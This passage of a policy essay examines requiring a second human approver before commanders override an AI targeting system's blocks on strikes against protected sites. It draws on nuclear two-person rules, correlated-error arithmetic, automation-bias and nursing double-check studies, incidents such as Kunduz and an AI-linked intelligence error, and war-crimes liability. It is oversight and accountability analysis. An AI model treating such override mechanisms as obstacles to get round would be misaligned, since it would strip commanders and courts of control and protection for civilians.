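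NATO goes further for nuclear weapons used collectively, because every member of its governing council must agree. This requirement does not stop the United States, Britain or France from using its own weapons.

Lewis and Tertrais also write that, in some states, the law may require a separate official to verify each nuclear step and report through a different chain of command. This form of two-person rule would suit overrides well. The approver in the override gate could report in the same way, so that someone outside the commander's unit would notice if the approver agreed to everything.

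### What carries over to overrides

Two-person control of nuclear weapons applies to a rare act that is forbidden by default. Missile crews may not launch until they receive an order, and no American crew has ever received a real one. Overrides are similar because a blocked attack stays forbidden until someone authorises it. But commanders may order dozens of ordinary strikes in a day, so the nuclear example is weak support for requiring two signatures on each one. The example also becomes less relevant to overrides if poor data makes them routine.

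The larger difference is that two launch officers only check whether codes match, while the second person approving an override of an AI system's protections has to judge the commander's reasons. Checking codes would stop an impostor but not a mistaken commander. To judge the commander's reasons, as Udall wanted the vice president to judge the president's, the second approver needs evidence, some time and a clear right to refuse.

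Some of the working rules are still worth copying. Both people should understand the task, which for overrides means knowing how the no-strike list works and what old imagery may not show. It would be excessive to put every officer who might approve an override through the screening for nuclear duty, but a small group of duty officers could receive special training and regular review.

The main objections to requiring a second approver for the president are also weaker for lower-ranking commanders. If the approver for the hospital strike cannot be reached, the strike is delayed, whereas a president who cannot act during a nuclear attack may lose the means to respond. A field commander also lacks the president's constitutional claim to decide alone, so superiors could require a second signature by changing the rules of engagement.

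## Does a second person catch what the first one misses?

A second signature is worth the delay only if the second approver refuses bad overrides that the commander would have approved. How often that happens depends on how careful each person is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

In this section, a bad override is one that someone who knew all the facts would refuse. Suppose the commander approves 10% of bad overrides, and the second approver, judging the same cases, also approves 10%. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes the other's no more likely, only 1% of bad overrides will get both approvals.

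In practice their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A correlated error is a mistake two checkers make together because they share the same data, training or pressure. Let *p* be the share of bad overrides that each person approves, and *r* the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the two always go wrong on the same cases. The share of bad overrides that both approve is then

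*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent approvers.

The second approver will also refuse some overrides that should go ahead. If each person wrongly refuses 10% of good overrides, two people deciding independently will refuse 19% of them, because either person can block the request. The table assumes that the two people's wrongful approvals are as correlated as their wrongful refusals.

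| Correlation between the two people's mistakes | Bad overrides that both approve | Good overrides that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The more the two people's errors are correlated, the fewer bad overrides the second approver stops and the fewer good ones they wrongly block, both in the same proportion. If each person wrongly approves a share *p* of bad overrides and wrongly refuses a share *q* of good ones, and their errors have correlation *r* in both cases, then adding a second approver to a commander acting alone stops a further *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of bad overrides and blocks a further *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) of good ones. An approver who always makes the same mistakes as the commander changes no decisions but still delays the strike.

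By the time a request reaches the second approver, the commander has already approved it. An independent approver stops 90% of the bad requests that get that far, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the commander's stops 45%.

Two people who have never met can make highly correlated mistakes. Suppose 90% of bad requests contain an easily spotted error, and each approver passes only 2% of those. The other 10% rest on a false database entry that both approvers consult, and each passes 82% of those. Each approver then passes 10% of bad requests overall, but both pass nearly 7%, a correlation of about 0.64. Forbidding them to talk to each other would not help, because both would still rely on the false entry.

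### Pairs in a flight simulator

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. On a simulated flight, they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch several gauges and respond when the aircraft passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told the students the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

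The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, students missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map would have shown the mistake each time. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students trained about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

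The pairs had a weaker check than the one proposed for overrides. The co-pilot monitored the flight while working through a set of 75 multiplication problems, and the pilot pressed all the buttons, so no action required the co-pilot's agreement. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. A parallel simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. The results are good evidence that a busy colleague watching the same screen adds little, but much weaker evidence about an approver whose only job is to examine one blocked strike.

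Two other experiments in Skitka's report suggest why the pairs did no better. In one, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. If the aid makes people stop looking, both members of a pair will probably stop.

In the other experiment, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. After learning how reliable each source was, most chose the more reliable one, and on average they did not favour the computer. Skitka took this as a sign that people follow bad instructions mainly because they fail to check anything else, and that they weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when it is in front of them. An override screen should therefore show the evidence against the strike beside the evidence for it, so that the approver does not have to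 search for it.

These experiments are more than 25 years old, and the automated aid they used was far simpler than a modern AI model. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have required two people to agree before acting on an AI's recommendation or overriding its refusal.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience than armies with requiring two people to agree on routine decisions. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

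Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a dose calculation. For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those with a single check, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.65 to 1.21.

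Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks, too few to establish how well independent checking works. They did show that people in a busy workplace can follow a two-person rule without the second person checking independently. The second nurse was present and took part, so a record of signatures would have looked almost perfect. An armed force that counted signatures on overrides could be misled in the same way.

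The results were better when nurses chose to double-check doses that did not require it. The odds of an error in these 416 doses were 29% lower than in other doses that did not require a second check. More careful nurses may have been more likely to ask for a check, which would exaggerate the benefit. But people may also check properly when they have reason to suspect a mistake. A blocked strike gives them such a reason if blocks are rare and usually right.

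Other studies have had mixed results. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, a difference so small that the original researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically. In Westbrook's hospital, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combined with that difference in error rates, this means roughly 124 hours of checking for each error prevented. That would be very little time to spend preventing a strike on a hospital full of patients, though it is a lot of nursing time for one late tablet.

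A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the reviewed studies were of good quality. One found a significant benefit, another found none, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses practise it, does not work. That goes too far, because the review left open whether it works.

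Zhao and colleagues reviewed ten studies of what affects whether nurses follow double-checking rules and four of ways to improve compliance. Common reasons for skipping or rushing the second check were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also thought the check unnecessary. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse on a children's ward saw no need to recheck a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An officer could easily reason the same way about a building that another unit struck last week. In the simulated ward of *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

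### How a second check can reduce care

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding backups can make a dangerous system less safe. He describes three ways this can happen with guards at nuclear sites. Each new guard might turn out to be a thief or saboteur. Guards may also put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. Finally, managers who feel safer may take more risks elsewhere.

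Requiring a second approver for overrides could weaken protections in three ways. Each additional approver has credentials that could be stolen. Commanders may send up doubtful requests because someone else will check them, while the second approver may assume that no commander would ask without good reason. Headquarters staff who trust the procedure may also allow strikes closer to hospitals than before.

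Sharing a decision may make both people less careful, and the earlier formula shows how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of a second approver. If a careful commander acting alone approves 10% of bad overrides, two independent approvers do better only while each approves less than about 32%. With a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 17%. Two slightly careless people who share the same information can therefore do worse than one careful person. Naming a responsible officer is meant to prevent this loss of care, but whether the threat of liability does so is a separate question.

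### Confirmation without checking in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a Taliban compound. According to Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they had taken off early without a no-strike list, and the coordinates they received led them to an empty field. They then searched by eye and found a building that looked like their target.

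The crew reported the new coordinates to senior officials, who assumed the crew were right and confirmed the target without checking their own no-strike list, although the procedure required them to check it. Ground troops also confirmed the target, although they couldn't see the building and had been fighting for nearly five days. In Drake's account, three groups agreed on the target, but the two confirmations added no new information. Nobody compared the coordinates with the list at headquarters, although doing so could have exposed the mistake.

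An override gate would have helped only if software had compared the new coordinates with the list and blocked the attack. Even then, the same officials might have approved the override without checking what the crew told them. The second approver needs a specific task, such as looking up the building and recording what its entry contains, because asking only whether they agree encourages them to trust the person who asked.

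### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a mistaken intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

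Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes CNN's account more fully. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers across the military treated like any other. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting this kind of document.

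Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. CNN did not name these officials. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that it is also unclear exactly how the error was discovered.

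Whether a procedure required the late review matters for the two-person proposal. If it did, formal checking worked. If one officer happened to become suspicious, the discovery was luck, and a required review would have been valuable. In either case, everyone who had accepted the report earlier relied on the same false finding, so their number gave no extra assurance. The reviewers found the error by checking how the analyst had produced the report.

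Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A second approver should therefore be able to open the original material, which here included the information about the manifest, and see on the screen which parts of the case an AI wrote. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, comparable errors had happened before, and the military had no common guidelines for catching them in targeting.

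### The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for high-risk systems that identify people by comparing faces, fingerprints or other physical features with a database. Under *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not apply to AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so the rule is only a model for military overrides.

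The rule's best feature is that the two people must verify the match "separately", which rules out a second person who merely signs below the first. However, both may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The recital also aims to avoid unnecessary burdens or delays, and suggests that automatically logging each person's verification could be enough. A log of two confirmations a minute apart can't show whether either person compared the photographs.

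The requirement also has a broad exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those areas, a false match can lead to someone's arrest or deportation. A military version with a similar exception for urgent operations might cover very few strikes.

The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers those intended for public authorities. It will therefore be some time before anyone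 can measure whether the second person catches false matches.

### What makes an approver independent

Giving the second approver separate data probably matters most. In the hospital example, the commander and the second approver may both be watching the drone video of men carrying crates. Noel Sharkey, who chairs a committee of experts on robot arms control, explains in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* how people build a story from incomplete information. Someone who sees men loading rakes onto a truck may conclude they are loading rifles. A second viewer who expects weapons could easily reach the same conclusion. The approver therefore needs at least one source the commander did not use.

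The override gate shows the approver the evidence before the commander's conclusion. This avoids a problem common in the hospital Westbrook studied, where the second person often heard the first person's answer before checking it. The gate would work better still if the approver also recorded a provisional answer to a factual question, such as whether any patients remain in the building, before reading the commander's argument. The log would then show whether the approver had changed their mind, and why.

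Rank affects whether people voice their doubts. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A captain may find it even harder to refuse a colonel, so the approver should be at least equal in rank to the person asking. It also helps if the approver belongs to a different chain of command, as long as the commander can't choose the approver or influence their next posting.

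The approver also needs time and attention. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control include enough time to deliberate, active thought about the attack and up-to-date knowledge of the area around the target. An officer supervising three other missions when the request arrives has divided attention, much like Skitka's co-pilots, who had multiplication problems to solve.

Independence has a price, because an officer far from the fighting may understand the situation less well and make more mistakes. When the two people have different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of bad overrides that both approve is

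*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In an invented example, a commander and a deputy each wrongly approve 10% of bad overrides, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.7. Both approve 7.3% of bad overrides. A distant officer wrongly approves 20%, but that officer's mistakes have a correlation of only 0.1 with the commander's, so both approve just 3.2%. An outsider who is wrong twice as often can therefore still be the better safeguard against bad overrides. But if the same error rates and correlations apply to good overrides, the commander and the deputy block about 13% of them, while the commander and the outsider block about 27%. The outsider is therefore a better choice when the protected site is a hospital, where a wrong approval does more harm, than when it is an empty warehouse.

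### Choosing the second approver

A military legal adviser is an obvious candidate for second approver. Lawyers know which questions to ask about a protected site, and saying no is a normal part of their job. However, they usually depend on others for the facts. If a commander asks whether it is lawful to strike an abandoned hospital that the enemy uses as an arms store, the lawyer may correctly say yes, but the strike will still kill patients if the hospital is not abandoned. Giving lawyers a formal power to block strikes might also discourage commanders from consulting them early and frankly. Lawyers would be more useful advising the second approver, except when the dispute is about the law, such as whether a warning gave the staff enough time to leave.

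An officer of equal rank from another unit understands the military problem and has less reason to fear the commander, so is better placed to question the facts. The main danger is that officers trade favours by approving each other's requests. A rota that assigns requests at random would make this harder. Officers from the same force will still share training and habits, so the approver should work with an intelligence analyst who can search for evidence outside the commander's file.

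Another AI would be faster than either and would have no career to protect. It could check the age of every source and look for contradictions in far more material than a person could read. According to Keating, Palantir, whose software US forces use for targeting, responded to the strike on the Minab school with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. That could catch some old data. But if both systems draw on the same database, they may repeat the same mistake, and an AI trained by the same company may share other weaknesses. In the case of the Chinese ship, using AI a second time did not help because the analyst asked it to format the findings, not test them.

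An AI cannot be held legally responsible for overriding a protection, and a human approver may defer to it. It should therefore be able to object or keep a block in place, but not supply the second signature. If it finds nothing wrong, the screen could list what it checked without giving a verdict, so that an officer doesn't mistake a search of old records for proof that a building is empty.

For most blocked strikes on sensitive sites, the best choice is therefore still the override gate's duty officer, with an AI added to search for contradictions. Before relying on this arrangement, an armed force could test it in exercises by giving commanders and approvers the same 200 bad requests, with each person working alone. If each group passed 20 requests and 11 of those were the same, the correlation between their errors would be 0.5, and the approvers would have stopped only 9 of the 20 bad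 requests that the commanders passed.

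## What the law already holds commanders and operators answerable for

The override gate records a named responsible officer before the strike, but being named does not make that officer guilty of a crime. If the hospital turned out to be full of patients, a court would apply the same law as after any other attack. Direct liability applies to people who commit, order or assist a crime, and would be the main risk for the commander and the second approver. Command responsibility could apply to a general who knew that the unit was bombing working hospitals and did nothing.

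Prison is not the only possible consequence. A wrongful strike can lead to criminal, disciplinary or state responsibility, and each has its own test.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What has to be shown | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual | A crime, including the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces | A breach of duty or orders, often through carelessness | Reprimand, or loss of command or rank |
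| State | The country | That its forces broke an international obligation | Compensation, an apology or a promise not to repeat the act |

The categories are largely independent, though they overlap a little because a US court-martial can try neglect of duty as an offence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes individuals liable without affecting the responsibility of states. A government could therefore owe compensation because its forces failed to take feasible precautions, even if no individual had committed a crime.

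### Direct liability for the strike

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a hospital that is not a military objective. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The statute's list of war crimes for civil wars includes attacks on hospitals but not excessive harm. If the men with the crates are insurgents in a civil war, ICC prosecutors could not bring the excessive-harm charge, regardless of how many patients died.

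Prosecutors must also prove that the commander acted with both intent and knowledge, which the statute normally requires. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and they know a fact if they are aware of it. The commander plainly meant to hit the building, so the dispute would be about whether he or she knew it was still a working hospital.

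A commander who honestly believed that the patients had left two months earlier has a defence, because the mistake means the commander lacked that knowledge. The statute does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to accept that a commander honestly held an absurd belief. A commander who knew the wards were full but thought an emergency made the attack legal would not have this defence.

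Whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime may depend on the court. Suppose analysts put the chance that patients remain at 30%, and the commander attacks without checking further. ICC judges have generally read the statute as requiring virtual certainty about a result, and 30% is far short of that. In 2003, however, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Under that standard, the commander's strike might be a war crime.

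Automated targeting makes this uncertainty more important because one commander may take the same risk many times. If each of ten strikes has an independent 30% chance of hitting an occupied hospital, the chance of at least one such hit is 97%. The commander is almost certain to kill patients somewhere, but not in any particular building. The statute doesn't make clear whether this near-certainty counts as knowledge.

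Most cases would never reach the ICC. It cannot take a case that a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. Unless the UN Security Council refers a situation, the court also needs the consent of either the state where the crime happened or the suspect's own state, which members give by joining. The United States has not joined, and an American commander would be much more likely to face a court-martial, where the charges could include murder, manslaughter and negligent homicide. The last two can cover careless killings that the Rome Statute does not.

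### Command responsibility in three cases

A superior is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Courts developed these tests over more than 70 years.

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender. US prosecutors accused his troops of 123 acts, including a campaign in Batangas province that brutally mistreated and killed more than 25,000 civilians. They did not allege that he had ordered any of these acts. A military commission heard 286 witnesses and sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945.

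In 1946, the U.S. Supreme Court held in General Yamashita's case that a commander has a duty to take appropriate measures within his power to control his troops, and can be personally liable if he fails to do so and crimes follow. The court rejected his lawyers' argument that the charge described no violation by Yamashita himself. It did not weigh the evidence or decide whether his measures had been adequate. The army executed him on 23 February 1946, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

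The ruling left open whether a commander had to know about the crimes to be guilty. In a dissenting passage reproduced on the history website PHDN, Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that the majority had never expressly answered this question. If knowledge was not required, a general could be hanged for crimes he had merely failed to discover.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2001), considered when superiors are liable for crimes they did not know about. The appeal concerned the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards had killed and tortured Serb detainees. The tribunal's statute made superiors liable if they "knew or had reason to know" of the crimes. The prosecution argued that this covered superiors who lacked information because they had seriously neglected to obtain it. The judges disagreed and held that a superior is criminally liable only if information was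 available that would have put him or her on notice.

That information can be general. The judges gave the example of a commander who has heard that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The commander need not have read a report of this, as long as it was available. A commander who could have found out but deliberately avoided doing so may also be presumed to know. But one who simply failed to set up a monitoring system might face only disciplinary action.

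The Čelebići judges also defined control. Zejnil Delalić had held several coordinating roles in the area, and prosecutors argued that substantial influence over the camp was enough to make him a superior. The judges rejected that argument and left his acquittal in place. As IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* records, a superior must have the material ability to prevent subordinates' offences or punish the offenders. This authority can be informal and can run through intermediaries, but influence alone is not enough.

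The Rome Statute uses "should have known" for military commanders, which sounds stricter than the ICTY's "reason to know." The ICTY judges thought there might be no material difference if "reason to know" requires a commander with general warning signs to inquire further.

The outcome of the ICC's best-known case on the subject depended on what a commander must do after learning of crimes. In 2002, Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, sent his forces into the Central African Republic to support its president. His soldiers murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges unanimously convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison (International Justice Monitor, 2018).

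The appeals judges of the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. They found that some of the criminal acts lay outside the charges. For the rest, they held that the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures. He had set up inquiries, for example, and said he had written to the Central African prime minister to request an international one. In their view, the trial judges had given too much weight to his wish to protect the militia's image and too little to the difficulty of investigating from another country. The trial judges had also failed to estimate how many crimes his troops had committed, which mattered because measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might be enough to deal with 20.

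The majority reasoned that a commander does not have to take every possible measure and may choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. It also said judges must avoid hindsight and identify specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the same circumstances. The two dissenting judges would have confirmed the conviction (International Criminal Court, 2018). The acquittal drew harsh criticism, according to International Justice Monitor.

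After the Bemba appeal, an override log could help prosecutors because it makes it easier to name some of the specific steps a commander could have taken. Suppose a brigade commander receives a log showing that one officer has overridden six blocks on hospital strikes while noting that patients were still inside. The commander could suspend that officer's access to the gate, order an inquiry or send the file to military prosecutors. All three steps take little effort, and a diligent commander would take at least one. If the officer then bombed a seventh hospital, the commander would find it very hard to claim that nothing more could have been done.

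### How US military law differs

The Pentagon accepts the principle of command responsibility in its law of war manual, as Kastenberg (2017) notes in *Command Responsibility in the Twenty-First Century*. Kastenberg stresses that liability there means being open to a legal accusation, not being found guilty. The named responsible officer's liability is best understood the same way.

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, under which US forces try their own members, has no separate offence of command responsibility. Prosecutors have to charge a commander's failure as an ordinary offence such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty. In the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre, the judge told the jury that Medina could be responsible for his soldiers' killings only if he actually knew about them and wrongfully failed to act. The US Army's field manual, in force since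 1956, also covered commanders who should have known through reports or other means.

Smidt, writing in the Military Law Review, considers the international standard arguably higher than the one US courts-martial apply. He recommends amending the Uniform Code of Military Justice to adopt it, which he expects would reduce war crimes. Congress has accepted a broader test for foreign enemies in the military commissions used for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, where a superior can be guilty if he or she "should have known" of a subordinate's crime.

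US law is stricter about a person's own carelessness. A service member who neglects a known duty can be charged with dereliction, and breaking a lawful general order is itself an offence. The Pentagon could enforce the two-person rule by issuing the override procedure as a general order. Prosecutors could then charge an officer who skipped a required check even if nobody died, and they would not have to prove a war crime. The log would contain much of the evidence.

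The reporting rules would also apply to bad overrides. The *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) describes a policy that requires military personnel, civilian employees and contractors to report possible violations up the chain of command, and the Department of Defense to investigate them thoroughly. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained that to report an incident, a unit commander needs only credible information that it merits further review, not a conclusion that a violation occurred. A log showing that someone overrode a block on striking a hospital, together with reports of dead patients, would probably meet that test. Commanders still have discretion over what action to take, so a report may not lead to a trial.

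### When a subordinate must refuse

The commander's approval does not automatically protect the operator who releases the weapon. Under the Rome Statute, superior orders are a defence to a war crime only if the operator was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. In a US court-martial, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

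A subordinate must therefore refuse an order that plainly requires a crime. The best-known description of such an order comes from an Israeli military court, which in the 1950s compared its illegality to a black flag flying above it. An order to shoot prisoners fits that description, but an order to attack a listed building doesn't if two officers have examined the building and declared it empty. If they are wrong, the operator may have no way of knowing.

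The situation changes if the operator's camera shows nurses pushing beds past a window. The approvals were based on the belief that the building was empty, and the operator now has evidence that it isn't. The operator should veto the strike and report what the camera shows. Going ahead would mean knowingly attacking patients, and the two signatures would offer little legal protection.

Two-person confirmation therefore strengthens the operator's defence if the attack turns out to be a crime, because a second signature makes the order look more lawful. It may also make the operator less willing to question the order. Armed forces could reduce this danger by showing the operator the facts behind the override, such as "no patients seen since 3 May", so that he or she can recognise when something contradicts them.

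### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous drone misidentifies a working hospital as a barracks and bombs it. No protection blocks the attack, so nobody overrides one. The commander who launched the drone neither intended it to hit a hospital nor knew that it would, and the programmer knew even less about the building. Neither has the state of mind that the Rome Statute requires for direct liability.

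Command responsibility does not make a commander liable for what a drone does on its own either, because it requires a crime by the commander's forces. The ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and a drone cannot form criminal intent. Judges would struggle to read "forces" as including a machine, because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

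The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The gap could arise even if everyone behaved carefully, or if ten people each made a mistake too minor to be a crime.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that any gap comes from institutional choices, not the technology. Commanders decide where to use a system and within what limits, and they remain responsible for an attack when they delegate its execution. They should not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave. Drake quotes a similar position from the Pentagon's law of war manual, that legal duties fall on people, not weapons.

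This is right about moral responsibility, but it leaves much of the gap in criminal liability open. Filler compares the commander to a Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another, and who loses command because the crew was badly prepared. Losing a command is a serious penalty, but it is not a criminal conviction. An unexpected malfunction is also not an intentional attack, even if the commander had a duty to understand the weapon.

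Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it by approving a category such as "enemy vehicles" when the weapon is switched on. The duty involves gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular target. An armed force that omits one of these tasks may breach the protocol, and its state may be responsible, but the Rome Statute does not make every failure to verify a crime.

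Several proposals would widen liability to fill the gap:

- Courts or legislatures could accept recklessness as enough for more war crimes. This would catch a commander who knew a drone often misread hospitals and used it beside one anyway. Drake argues that a lower mental threshold would not solve the problem, and it clearly wouldn't help when nobody recognised the risk.
- The law could treat an autonomous weapon like a subordinate whom the commander must supervise. The legal scholar Peter Margulies has proposed a version of this, with a duty to keep monitoring and assessing the system. It would give commanders a strong reason to test their weapons, but it would need new law or a generous reading of the old.
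- A separate, lesser offence could cover negligent supervision. Germany already has one for commanders who negligently fail to supervise a subordinate who then commits a foreseeable international crime, with a maximum of three years in prison. Extending it to machines would punish neglect without calling it a war crime.
- States could pay for serious harm without anyone proving individual fault. Rebecca Crootof calls such wrongs "war torts", and the title of Diego Mauri's chapter on state liability in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* puts the principle as "Killer Pays". Victims would have a better chance of compensation, but the threat might have little effect on an officer who never sees the bill.

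Drake finds flaws in war torts and in relying on administrative or military justice. Drake would instead weigh a weapon's military value against the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for its errors. If nobody can define the point at which autonomy makes that difficulty too great, Drake would ban further work on such weapons until someone can.

The gap is much narrower for overrides. When a commander lifts a system's block on a strike, the commander has made a decision about a particular building after receiving a particular warning. Prosecutors still have to prove what the commander knew, but they don't have to find a human decision in the software. The two-person proposal therefore deals best with cases that existing law already handles fairly well.

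### What an override record would prove

Courts have often had to reconstruct a commander's knowledge from scattered evidence. Case Matrix Network, which collects such evidence from past judgments, cites a May 1994 telephone call in which US official Prudence Bushnell raised a matter with the Rwandan general Augustin Bizimungu. An override record would be far more precise. It could show that at 14:05 the screen displayed a hospital code and a confirmation from the previous week, that the commander opened both, and that the strike request followed at 14:09.

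The record's effect would depend on what it contained. The table covers a case in which the strike killed patients in the building.

| What the record shows about the commander | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Had good, recent evidence that the hospital had closed | No crime, because the mistake was honest |
| Never opened a warning that the listing was a week old | Probably not a war crime, but possible discipline or a US charge for neglect |
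| Knew there was a serious chance that patients remained | Depends on whether the court accepts recklessness |
| Knew patients were there and saw no military use | Strong evidence of the war crime of attacking a hospital |
| Knew patients were there but had evidence of stored mortar rounds | Depends on whether the building was a military objective and, in a war between states, whether the expected harm was clearly excessive |

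In the last case, the commander might also have skipped the warning that the law requires before a misused hospital loses its protection. That would breach the Geneva Conventions, but it is less clearly a war crime under the Rome Statute, whose protection of hospitals depends on whether the building was a military objective.

An unread warning matters more for command responsibility than for direct liability. To convict the commander of intentionally attacking a hospital, ICC judges would need proof that the commander actually knew about the patients, and an unopened message proves only that the information was available. In the Čelebići judgment, available information was enough to put a superior on notice of subordinates' crimes. A general could therefore not escape liability by leaving a unit's override logs unopened if the logs contained signs of criminal attacks and not just honest mistakes.

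Frequent false warnings would weaken the record as evidence. If the system had flagged 40 closed hospitals that month and no open ones, the commander could plausibly claim to have learned nothing from the forty-first flag. The log should therefore keep earlier warnings and their outcomes. It should also preserve the screen as the commander saw it, because an investigator may later find information in the database that was not there at the time.

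Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* recommends that legal, technical and operational authorities sign regular reviews of each system, and that its logs link every stage, from data collection to use in the field, to identifiable people. These records could show that an analyst had reported the outdated listing months before the strike and that a manager had ignored the report. The manager probably would not have committed a war crime, but could face discipline.

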